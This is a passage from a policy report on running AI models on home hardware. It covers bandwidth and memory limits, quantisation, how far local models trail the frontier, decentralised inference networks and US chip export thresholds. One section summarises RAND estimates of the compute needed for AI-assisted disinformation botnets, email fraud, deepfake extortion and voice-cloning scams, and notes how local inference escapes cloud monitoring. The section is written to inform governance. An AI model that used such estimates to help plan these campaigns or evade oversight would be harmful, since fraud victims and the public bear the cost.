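To produce a token, the processor has to read every weight that the model uses for that token. When a device serves one person, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the speed cannot exceed

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

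where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read each second. Data centres get around this limit by answering many people at once, since a single reading of the weights can serve all of them.

| Model and device | Weights at 4 bits | Memory on the device | Weights read per token | Bandwidth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters on a phone | 2 GB | 12 GB | 2 GB | 70 GB/s | 35 tokens/s |
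| 30 billion parameters on an RTX 5090 graphics card | 15 GB | 32 GB | 15 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 119 tokens/s |
| 753 billion parameters on a PC that reads them from its drive | 377 GB | Far too little | 20 GB | 10 GB/s | 0.5 tokens/s |

The phone's figures are assumptions, though 70 GB per second is close to the memory bandwidth of Apple's M1 computer chip. At 16 bits per weight, the model on the phone would need 8 GB, most of the phone's memory. The figures for the RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card, come from *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026), which compares high-end consumer machines.

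The largest model in the table is the size of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and would fill the memory of twelve RTX 5090s. If it uses 40 billion parameters for each token and the PC fetches those from its drive as needed, a 500-token answer would take about 17 minutes. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a working program that uses this method to run a 1.5-terabyte model with 25 GB of memory, but slowly.

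A few desktop computers are an exception. All parts of an Apple processor share one pool of memory, which Javat and Kazakov note can be as large as 512 GB. A machine with that much memory could hold the 753-billion-parameter model at four bits per parameter. The memory bandwidth of Apple's M3 Ultra chip, 819 GB per second, would limit the machine to about 41 tokens per second.

### Getting more from the same memory

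Quantisation helps with both limits, because smaller weights take up less memory and are faster to read. Going from 16 bits to four cuts the memory needed for weights by three-quarters and quadruples the maximum speed. The speed gain in practice is smaller. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested Nvidia's own 4-bit format on its latest gaming cards. The cards produced 1.6 times as many tokens per second as with 16-bit weights and used 41% less energy, while quality fell by 2 to 4%.

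Below four bits per weight, models lose more quality, but people have found ways to limit the loss. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, describes a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that fits 284 billion parameters into 80.8 GB, or about 2.3 bits each. The programmer antirez made it by storing most of the weights in about two bits and the most sensitive ones in eight.

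The memory formula can also help check advertised claims. Edge0 (2026), which makes models for personal computers, reports that one with 145 billion parameters runs on a laptop using at most 29 GB of memory. That is only 1.6 bits per parameter, so the software must compress the weights very heavily or leave many on the drive. The company also reports a speed of more than 80 tokens per second and says the model rivals frontier cloud models.

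Distillation changes neither formula, but it can make a model of a given size more capable. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, released in September 2024, scored 26 on an early version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Four months later, DeepSeek published a model of the same size, built on Qwen and distilled from R1, that scored 41, according to data collected by the research institute Epoch AI. Both models need the same memory for their weights, but the distilled one takes longer to answer because it reasons at length first.

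A mixture-of-experts model runs faster than a conventional model of the same size but needs just as much memory. The device still has to hold all the weights, because any of them might be needed for the next token, but the processor reads only a small share of them for each token. If the 30-billion-parameter model in the table used 3 billion parameters per token, it would still need 15 GB of memory, but its speed ceiling would rise to nearly 1,200 tokens per second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* dates the change on laptops to August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, which uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token. It ran at 40 to 60 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro, while older 70-billion-parameter models ran at only 8 to 12 on the same machine.

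### Long conversations and batteries

A device also needs memory for the conversation. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Epoch AI estimates that this store, the KV cache, takes about 7 GB in a typical model after 8,000 tokens and 16 GB after 20,000. Some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens per answer. An RTX 5090 has room for a model of about 40 billion parameters with an 8,000-token conversation, but only about 25 billion with a 20,000-token one.

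Long conversations are also slower, since the processor has to read the cache as well as the weights. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that speed on recent MacBook Pros falls by 30 to 50% after about 10,000 tokens. Newer model designs reduce this slowdown. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026. Three-quarters of its layers use a store that stays the same size as the conversation grows, according to *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (Hermes, 2026), a post that an AI agent wrote for a personal blog.

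A phone's battery is a further limit. Suppose a phone has a 15-watt-hour battery and uses 5 watts while it generates 35 tokens per second. A 20,000-token answer would take nearly ten minutes and use about 5% of the battery. That is acceptable for an occasional hard question but not for an agent that works all day. Heat can also slow phones during long tasks, because they have no fans. Javat and Kazakov found that even among Apple's small computers, one with a fan kept up its speed on longer tasks better than one without.

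### Speeds on real machines

In *Silicon Showdown* (May 2026), Javat and Kazakov ran large open-weight models on an RTX 5090 and several Apple machines. The table gives the speeds they measured, in tokens per second. The Apple machines used 4-bit weights throughout.

| Model | RTX 5090, 32 GB | Apple M3 Ultra, 96 GB | Apple M4 Pro, 64 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters, 3 billion used per token) | 151.3 at 6 bits | 55.0 | 53.6 |
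| Llama 3.3 (70 billion, all used) | 46.5 at 3 bits; 2.3 at 4 bits | 13.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-Next (80 billion, 3 billion used per token) | 76.1 at 2 bits; 4.7 at 4 bits | 49.1 | 52.3 |

The RTX 5090 is easily the fastest machine as long as the model fits in the card's memory. Llama at four bits is too big, so a quarter of it sits in the PC's main memory, and the speed drops by 95%. The connection between the card and main memory carries only 32 to 64 GB per second, so the card spends nearly all its time waiting for that quarter. The owner can compress the model further to make it fit, but it then reasons less well.

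These results also show that the speed formula is a fairly good guide for models that use all their weights, but sets much too high a ceiling for mixture-of-experts models. For Llama, it gives ceilings of about 23 tokens per second on the M3 Ultra and 8 on the M4 Pro, and both machines reached more than half of that. For Qwen3-Next on the M4 Pro, it gives 182, but the machine reached only 52. Qwen3-Next reads so few weights for each token that other work, such as choosing which weights to use, takes up most of the time.

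The tests used prompts of at most about 500 tokens and answers of 256, so the results are a fair guide to short exchanges but overstate how well the machines perform on long work. On a very small model, the M3 Ultra produced up to 23 times as many tokens per unit of energy as the RTX 5090. This ratio is rough because the tests used different tools to measure power on the two machines.

In a January 2026 study, Knoop and Holtmann looked at what a small business could do with gaming cards. They ran four open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on the RTX 5090 and two cheaper 16 GB cards, the RTX 5070 Ti and 5060 Ti, sending 4 to 256 requests at once. The RTX 5090 produced 3.5 to 4.6 times as many tokens per second as the 5060 Ti, and began answering 21 times sooner when the prompt included long documents. The cheapest cards were still good value for short requests, which they began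 answering in under a second.

The number of requests a device can handle at once may matter more to a regulator than its speed. One PC with a graphics card that cost about $2,000 can serve a whole office without a cloud provider. Knoop and Holtmann put the cost of electricity at $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens, or $0.02 to $0.09 with hardware included. They calculate that a firm using 30 million tokens a day would save enough over cheap cloud services to recover the price of the hardware in under four months. Few people at home would come near that volume, since a model writing 100 tokens per second, day and night, produces fewer than 9 million a day.

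### How far home hardware trails the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. It calculated that, at four bits per weight, the largest model that fits on Nvidia's top card has about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090. It then fitted one straight line to the scores of the best open-weight models within those limits over time and another to those of frontier models. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

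| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The lag between small and frontier models is longest on tests where people judge the answers. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open-weight models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest. However, small models' scores on LM Arena were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

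*Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work in this area, runs to late October 2026 and has no newer estimate for gaming cards. Epoch AI's more recent estimates cover open-weight models of any size, most of which need a server. These models were four months behind the frontier in general ability in May 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October.

Other data from Epoch AI allow a rough update for gaming cards. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, was released in February 2026 and scores 144.9 on Epoch's capabilities index. The frontier reached 144.6 at the end of March 2025 and 147 two weeks later, so the small model was about 11 months behind. This estimate is very uncertain, because the plausible range for the small model's score spans about ten points, or roughly nine months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points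 a year.

In a July 2026 essay, the commentator solresol estimated a longer delay, putting gaming cards 14 to 28 months behind the frontier and ordinary office computers 26 to 40 months behind. These are personal judgements, and solresol admits to a terrible record as a forecaster. Solresol also expects small models to take longer still to become as dependable as the frontier models they catch up with.

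Epoch AI estimates that models running on a gaming PC can match a new capability on tests between six months and a year after it first appears. People who would keep oversight focused on data centres hope to use this delay to prepare defences. It may be long enough to repair known software flaws, but hardly long enough to change how hospitals or laboratories work.

When the frontier moves quickly, a model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 in June, 3.4 months after a closed model first reached that score. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

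### Scores in late 2026

The table compares models that fit on a PC with other models on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, released in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Model | Score | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | Anthropic and its cloud partners |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | Anthropic and its cloud partners |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Anyone with a large enough server, once its developer publishes the weights |
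| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | OpenAI |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 25 | Anyone with about 18 GB of memory to spare |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | Anyone with a good gaming card |

Qwen4-35B-A3B has the highest score of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The model nearly matches GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's hosted models, but scores 40 points lower than Fable 5.2, whose score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

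Small models had seemed much closer a few months earlier. In August, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called Qwen3.8-27B "truly astonishing" because it scored 52 on the previous version of the index, within a point of GLM-5.2. Fable 5 had scored 60 on that version in June. The Qwen model scores 20 on version 5.

Newer frontier models account for some of this change, but the tests changed too. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA-Diamond, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's estimate, from its index because the best models had almost nothing left to gain on it. Version 5 of the index gives 60% of its weight to tests whose questions or answers are private, so that developers cannot train on them. When the index moved to version 5, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models of any size widened from 3 points to 12. The scores alone do not show whether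 developers had tuned the open-weight models to the public tests or the new tests require skills that these models lack.

Phone-size models are further behind the frontier. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)* scores that model at 23 on the older index when it answers without reasoning first. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the frontier at 57 on the same index and the best models below 32 billion parameters at about 40.

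Models that run on phones do better on narrow tasks. The investor Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, 23 months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. A match on this one benchmark is weak evidence that the two models are equally useful in general.

### Where small models still fall short

A small model has fewer weights in which to store facts. Tunguz compares a large model to an expert who can go straight to an answer, while a small one has to work more of it out. This extra reasoning can raise a small model's score, but it takes many more tokens. In March, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that each of Alibaba's four Qwen3.5 models below 10 billion parameters wrote more than 230 million tokens to complete the index, significantly more than frontier models. A phone generating 35 tokens per second would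 need about 76 days to write 230 million. The owner can make up for missing knowledge by giving the model a search tool or documents to read, but these lengthen the prompt and use more memory.

Small differences in accuracy matter more on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish about 61% of such tasks, compared with 8% for a model that is right 95% of the time. The two would score almost the same on a test of single questions. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, which helps the better model too.

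This is probably one reason small models do worse on the new index. One of its tests, AA-Briefcase, gives models office projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of files. In another, a programming task counts as successful only if the software's maintainers would accept the change. The more favourable results that Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported for local models came from single questions.

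The index also tests how often a model makes up an answer when it lacks the information to give a correct one. Such unreliability is a serious problem for a business that wants to run a model unsupervised. It may matter less to a malicious user who can recognise a correct answer, because they can ask a local model the same question a hundred times for only the cost of electricity.

### Cheaper inference and dearer memory

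*The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study, found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI also found a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, although the rate varied a lot between tasks.

Fable 5.2 costs an average of $26.54 per task in the Artificial Analysis index. If prices keep falling at the rate in the MIT study, the same performance would cost $0.27 to $1.06 in two years. Small models are getting cheaper too. Hermes reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B costs $0.55 per task, compared with $3.53 for Qwen3.8-27B, which scores lower and was less than four months old in early December.

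These are cloud prices, and only part of the fall helps people who run models at home. *The Price of Progress* attributes the fall to competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Competition between cloud companies doesn't help someone run a model on an old laptop, and may remove a reason to do so. Better algorithms help everyone, because they produce the same quality with fewer weights or fewer tokens.

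Better algorithms account for most of the improvement in the models laptops can run. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the maximum memory on the most expensive MacBook Pro stayed at 128 GB, and its bandwidth rose by about half. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* finds that the best open-weight model it could run went from 10 to 47 on the index of that time. A score of 40 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20, so these scores show a real improvement but don't support the article's claim that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months.

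High memory prices will slow this trend but not stop it. They are the reason the Pixel 11 Pro has less memory than its predecessor. At four bits per weight, each gigabyte a manufacturer leaves out means room for 2 billion fewer parameters, which is half the size of a typical AI model for phones. Having less memory limits mixture-of-experts models most, because they need a lot of it for the speed they offer. Buyers of cheap phones will probably wait longest for capable models, including buyers in countries with few data centres to use instead.

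High memory prices do not affect the devices people already own. Hermes cites users who ran Qwen4-35B-A3B at over 100 tokens per second on the AMD RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card launched in 2022, on the day Alibaba released the model. High prices slow purchases of new devices, but each new model release makes existing ones more capable, so a government could not count on prices alone to keep strong models off home computers.

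## How much can be done without a data centre

A home computer can run a useful model, but it does far less work in a day than a data centre. That limit only protects people from harms that take a lot of computing. Some frauds need a few thousand short messages, which a modern graphics card can easily generate. But a government or company that wants thousands of AI agents working at once needs many chips.

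### The computing power behind four harmful campaigns

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), RAND researcher Puri estimated how much computing an attacker would need to repeat four well-known kinds of campaign using AI models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri concludes that consumer hardware could easily handle nearly all of these campaigns.

Puri first looked at how small capable models have become, using the scores and sizes of more than 5,000 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Puri averaged each model's results on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. The size needed to average 35%, which Puri took to be the 25th percentile of size among models that had reached that score, fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, and Puri accepts that developers may have tuned some models to the tests.

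For the simulation, Puri based each campaign on a historical case to keep its scale realistic, and worked out how much text, imagery and speech a model would have to produce. Puri then measured the compute needed to produce each item on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and repeated the calculation with many combinations of model size, message length and deadline. The last column of the table shows the largest output in Puri's ranges divided by the shortest time allowed.

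| Campaign | Historical case | Output Puri assumes | Fastest pace required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation botnet | About 65,000 posts from 13,000 automated accounts around the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens, in 15 to 30 days | 8 tokens per second |
| Email fraud against a company | Ubiquiti Networks, which lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 messages of 100 to 500 tokens, in 15 to 30 days | 10 tokens per second |
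| Extortion with fake sexual images | DeepNude, an image program released in 2019 | 75,000 to 150,000 images, in 50 to 100 days | One image every 29 seconds |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Telephone scams reported in 2023 | A spoken reply of 10 to 30 tokens, within 1 to 2 seconds | 30 tokens per second, plus converting speech to text and back |

An RTX 5090 can produce up to 119 tokens per second with a 30-billion-parameter model, the largest size Puri considers. Of the four campaigns, only the telephone fraud has to happen in real time, so the other three could run overnight on a slower machine.

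Puri also raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for work that the simulation leaves out, such as lengthy reasoning before a model writes. Some of the resulting estimates exceed the capacity of a single V100 or of the M2 Ultra chip in Apple's desktop computers. Ten V100s would be enough for every campaign, and Puri says they cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

### What the simulation leaves out

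Generating the material is only part of a successful crime, and Puri does not estimate how often any of these campaigns would succeed. For the email fraud, Puri assumes that the attacker already controls the necessary company accounts. A botnet needs thousands of accounts that the social network does not close, and fraudsters have to collect the money without getting caught. The number of posts in a disinformation campaign is also a poor measure of how many people changed their minds.

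The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit botnet both happened before modern language models existed, so neither needed AI computing power. A local model mainly saves an attacker the labour of writing. That could lead to many more attempts, but the simulation can't show how many.

Puri also concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough. The studies Puri cites give partial support. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote more persuasive political messages than a human control group did. In another, people could identify fake faces only about 60% of the time. The evidence on fraudulent emails is less direct, because it comes from Claude 3.5, a hosted model. Puri argues that several small open-weight models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public ranking of chatbots.

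### Why lower compute limits would not help

Puri concluded that if governments lowered their compute limits enough to prevent such campaigns, they would disrupt too much legitimate work. According to Puri, five ordinary business and research jobs each take more computing than any of the campaigns.

This does not seem to be true of all five. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 7 billion parameters would therefore need

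2 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (65,000 × 75) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations

to write 65,000 posts of 75 tokens. Puri's estimate for a day of transcription at a 20-person call centre is only 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> operations. But the estimate for predicting the structures of 559 proteins is 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>, so a limit strict enough to stop the botnet would still stop ordinary biomedical research.

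Compute limits may be more effective against harms that grow with scale, such as Puri's examples of drone swarms and mass surveillance. But even mass surveillance can take fairly little hardware. Suppose a government wants a model with 30 billion parameters to read 1,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 100 million people. This takes about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a day, which roughly 70 H100 chips could perform at half their theoretical speed. That is far more computing power than a home PC has, but only a small fraction of a data centre's. Analysing video of the same people would take much more computing power.

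### Inference scaling

Models often give better answers when they use more computation on each question, for example by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that increasing computation per question tenfold can improve results as much as increasing training computation by a factor of three to ten.

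Suppose a hard problem takes 1,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each. A PC that generates 100 tokens per second would need 2.3 days, while a data centre running 1,000 copies of the model, each at that speed, would need just over three minutes. Someone with one problem and no deadline could wait for the PC, but 10,000 such problems would take it 63 years.

Inference scaling may therefore keep the most demanding uses in data centres. As Ord points out, if every task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Downloaded or stolen weights also become less valuable, because whoever has them must still pay for the computation. However, a company can divide inference between many smaller sites more easily than it can divide training. Ord expects this to make KYC rules, export controls on chips and monitoring of the largest data centres less effective.

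An attacker who needs only a few answers, however, could get by with a weaker model by using a great deal of computation on each question. Ord gives the example of someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons. But extra computation helps most when a correct answer is easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. The gains often level off, and may not make up for facts that a small model lacks.

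Developers can also use the extra computation during training, so that users no longer need it. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program. The program searched through many possible moves, and DeepMind trained its network to predict the results of the search. After many rounds, the program had a rating of 5,185 with the search, far above the best human players. Without the search, its rating was 3,055, still professional level. Ord thinks it is unclear how far this process could take language models. If it works well, a developer could do the extra computation once in a data centre, and anyone with the weights could benefit from it at home.

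In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) suggests that regulators should monitor inference compute as well as training compute. Cloud companies already measure how much computing each customer rents, so this seems feasible for hosted models. Such monitoring would not cover an attacker who is willing to wait for a model to run on their own PC.

### How a decentralised inference network works

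People who want to run a model that is too large for any of their machines can pool the machines instead. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below it, so different computers can hold different parts of the stack. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, describe Petals, a system in which volunteers share large models this way. It produces each token in four steps:

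1. The user's computer turns the latest token into a list of numbers and sends it to the first volunteer's machine.
2. That machine runs its layers and sends the result, usually a few kilobytes, to the next machine.
3. The other machines do the same in turn.
4. The last machine returns its result to the user's computer, which chooses the next token and starts again.

Each machine stores its own results for earlier tokens, so it only has to process the new one. Because machines can drop out at any time, the user's computer keeps a copy of what it sent to each machine, and a replacement can use the copy to rebuild the missing results. In a test on a small model, Borzunov and colleagues made one transfer in a thousand fail. On a long text, a system that started again after each failure slowed from 15.5 tokens per second to 0.48, while Petals slowed from 10.7 to 7.8.

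Every token has to pass through every machine, so the delays add up:

time per token = sum over all machines of (computing time + connection delay + data sent / bandwidth)

Borzunov and colleagues measured the effect by adding an artificial delay to the connections between machines. The table gives speeds in tokens per second for one user with a bandwidth of 100 megabits per second.

| Model and machines | Round trip under 5 ms | Round trip of 100 ms |
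|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters, on 3 machines | 2.29 | 1.57 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters, on 3 machines | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| BLOOM on 12 smaller simulated machines | 1.24 | 0.57 |

The longer round trip added about 0.2 seconds per token with three machines and 0.95 seconds with 12, or roughly 65 to 80 milliseconds per machine. Bandwidth made little difference because one user's data is small.

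Borzunov and colleagues also used Petals to run BLOOM on 14 real servers in Europe and North America, and it produced 0.83 tokens per second. They calculated that a single graphics card fetching the weights from a PC's main memory could produce at most 0.18 tokens per second. Petals was therefore several times faster than the single card, but would still have taken ten minutes to produce a 500-token answer.

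### Faster networks in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems try to use fewer machines and keep them busier. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran a model with 32 billion parameters on seven gaming cards in separate data centres, with delays of about 10 milliseconds between them. Its software favours short chains of machines, because each extra machine usually adds more communication time than it saves in computing time. The network completed up to 0.43 requests per second, or about 37,000 a day, which could be plenty for a medium-sized organisation. Machines in people's homes would probably have slower and less reliable connections.

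In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) split a model with 30 billion parameters between RTX 5090 cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Communication over these connections took 57% of the inference time, compared with 18% when the machines were in one data centre.

Chen and colleagues' own system, BloomBee, compresses the data and lets each card start on new requests while it sends the results of earlier ones. Bandwidth matters much more when 32 requests run together, since each machine has to pass on 416 kilobytes per step instead of the 13 for a single request. With that many requests over simulated connections of 20 megabits per second, BloomBee produced 67 tokens per second in total, 1.76 times as many as Petals. But each request received only about two tokens per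 second. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend such networks for jobs that can wait, such as processing large collections of documents.

A quantised model with 30 billion parameters fits on one RTX 5090, so its owner gains nothing by splitting it between machines over the internet. A network makes more sense for GLM-5.2, which needs at least twelve of these cards. If each machine added 75 milliseconds, as in the Petals tests with the longer delay, the network could give one user about one token per second. That is only about twice the limit for a single PC that reads the weights from its drive, and far below the limit for an Apple desktop that holds them all in memory. With round trips of 10 milliseconds, the network might reach ten tokens per second.

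Members also have to trust each other. In *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that participants may return false or late results. They also do not assume that data passing between machines stays confidential. Someone who chose local inference for privacy, or someone planning a crime, might not want strangers to process their requests.

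### What decentralised training shows about inference

Training can cope with slow connections better than this kind of inference can. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many people contribute hardware and nobody is in overall control. In the most common method, each participant trains a complete copy of the model on different data, and the participants combine their changes from time to time.

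Kryś and colleagues give an example in which each batch of data takes four seconds to process and combining participants' changes over the internet takes 60. Participants spend 6% of their time training if they combine their changes after every batch, and 97% if they do so after every 500 batches. A network like Petals cannot delay communication in this way, because it must finish each token before starting the next.

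Limited memory, unreliable machines and untrustworthy participants are problems for both. Kryś and colleagues add that running a large open-weight model for many users still takes expensive hardware, most of it in data centres.

Scattered machines do much better if each can hold the whole model and work on its own questions, because they then need to exchange very little data. Some training already works this way. A developer can improve a reasoning model by having it attempt many problems and then training it on the scores. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in a decentralised network to generate the attempts for its INTELLECT-2 model. An attacker could also run separate copies of a small model on many computers, and ten PCs would do about ten times as much work as one.

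Training a frontier model this way is much harder. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. The biggest active network it found, Templar, was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The compute used in decentralised runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

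Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can find enough hardware to catch up this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. A network as expensive as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>, but Bitcoin, unlike a volunteer project, pays its contributors.

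Decentralised training could cause trouble for regulators well before it reaches frontier scale. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At the speed Epoch AI reports, Templar could pass that limit in about 13 days. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps growing, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs within a decade.

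### Which activities need concentrated compute

| Activity | Hardware needed | Main limit without a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Producing text, images or cloned speech for a fraud or disinformation campaign | One good PC, or several | Accounts, money and people, rather than computing |
| Answering a few hard questions with no deadline | A PC, if a capable enough model fits | The model's knowledge and reliability |
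| Processing many documents with a large open-weight model | A company server, or a decentralised network | Slow answers, and little privacy in a network |
| Using a large open-weight model interactively | A desktop with a great deal of memory, or a small server | The price of the hardware |
| Running thousands of frontier-level agents at once | Data centres | The number of chips, and access to the best weights |
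| Training a frontier model | One or more very large data centres | The total amount of compute |

Attacks on software are hard to place in the table. A PC may be able to find one flaw in one program in a few days, if a small model can do it at all. Searching thousands of programs before their owners can repair them takes far more computing, which favours large organisations.

Strategic advantage from AI depends more on concentrated compute than most AI-enabled crimes do. A country or company competes on how much work its AI systems can do and how soon it has the best ones. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead even if decentralised training improves, because those companies can adopt any useful method and run it on more chips. In MIT Sloan's account of the "meek models" argument by MIT researchers, regulators have only a brief "governance window" to prepare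 stronger safety standards before this lead shrinks.

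## Whether export controls can reach small devices

American export controls on chips cover almost none of the devices people use for local inference. A laptop's AI processor would have to be about 15 times faster for the rules to apply, and only the most powerful gaming cards exceed the limit. The controls do affect the servers that companies use to run large open-weight models, and since November 2026 they have also restricted cloud inference.

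### How the rules measure a chip

Each type of controlled product has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, introduced the two tiers of control described below in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

The entry for 3A090, which the Federal Register (2025) prints in full, relies on two measures. The first is total processing performance:

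TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so chip makers usually count it as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. In practice, TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the exporter uses the highest. The exporter also adds up the scores of all the processing units on the chip, and ignores sparsity, a shortcut that can double the advertised speed by skipping zeros.

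The second measure is performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could replace one large chip with several small ones, each just below the limit.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b, first test | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
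| b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it falls under paragraph a. A chip with the same TPP and an area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 4 and falls under paragraph b. If the area is 1,000 square millimetres, the chip falls under neither paragraph.

These numbers come from the January 2025 text. BIS has since changed which buyers need a licence, but its summary of the November 2026 rule lists no change to the thresholds.

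Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both paragraphs unless their TPP is at least 4,800, and a computer does not come under the related controls merely because it contains such an exempt chip. For chips at or above that threshold, the seller may still be able to use a licence exception, which requires notifying BIS before a sale to China. The exemption depends on how the maker designs and markets the chip, so it does not stop a buyer from filling a data centre with gaming cards.

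### A laptop, a gaming card and a data-centre chip

A laptop processor that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 40 × 8 = 320. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the RTX 5090, but that figure includes sparsity, so only half of it counts under the rules.

| Chip | Operations per second, in trillions | Bits | TPP | Share of the 4,800 limit | Number nominally equal to one H100 |
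|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop AI processor | 40 | 8 | 320 | 7% | 49.5 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 | 140% | 2.4 |
| H100 data-centre chip | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 330% | 1 |

The laptop's true score may be higher, because its graphics circuits often share a chip with the AI processor. If those circuits added 80 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the score would be 960, a fifth of the limit. An AI processor that doubled in speed every two years would take about eight years to get from 320 to the limit of 4,800.

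Server processors are closer to the thresholds. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that few general-purpose processors were advanced enough to meet them, but projected that the share would grow. Alibaba's cloud business was already advertising Intel's server processors as an alternative to dedicated AI chips for running models. The controls could therefore gradually extend to ordinary servers without covering laptops.

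### Why fifty laptops do not equal an H100

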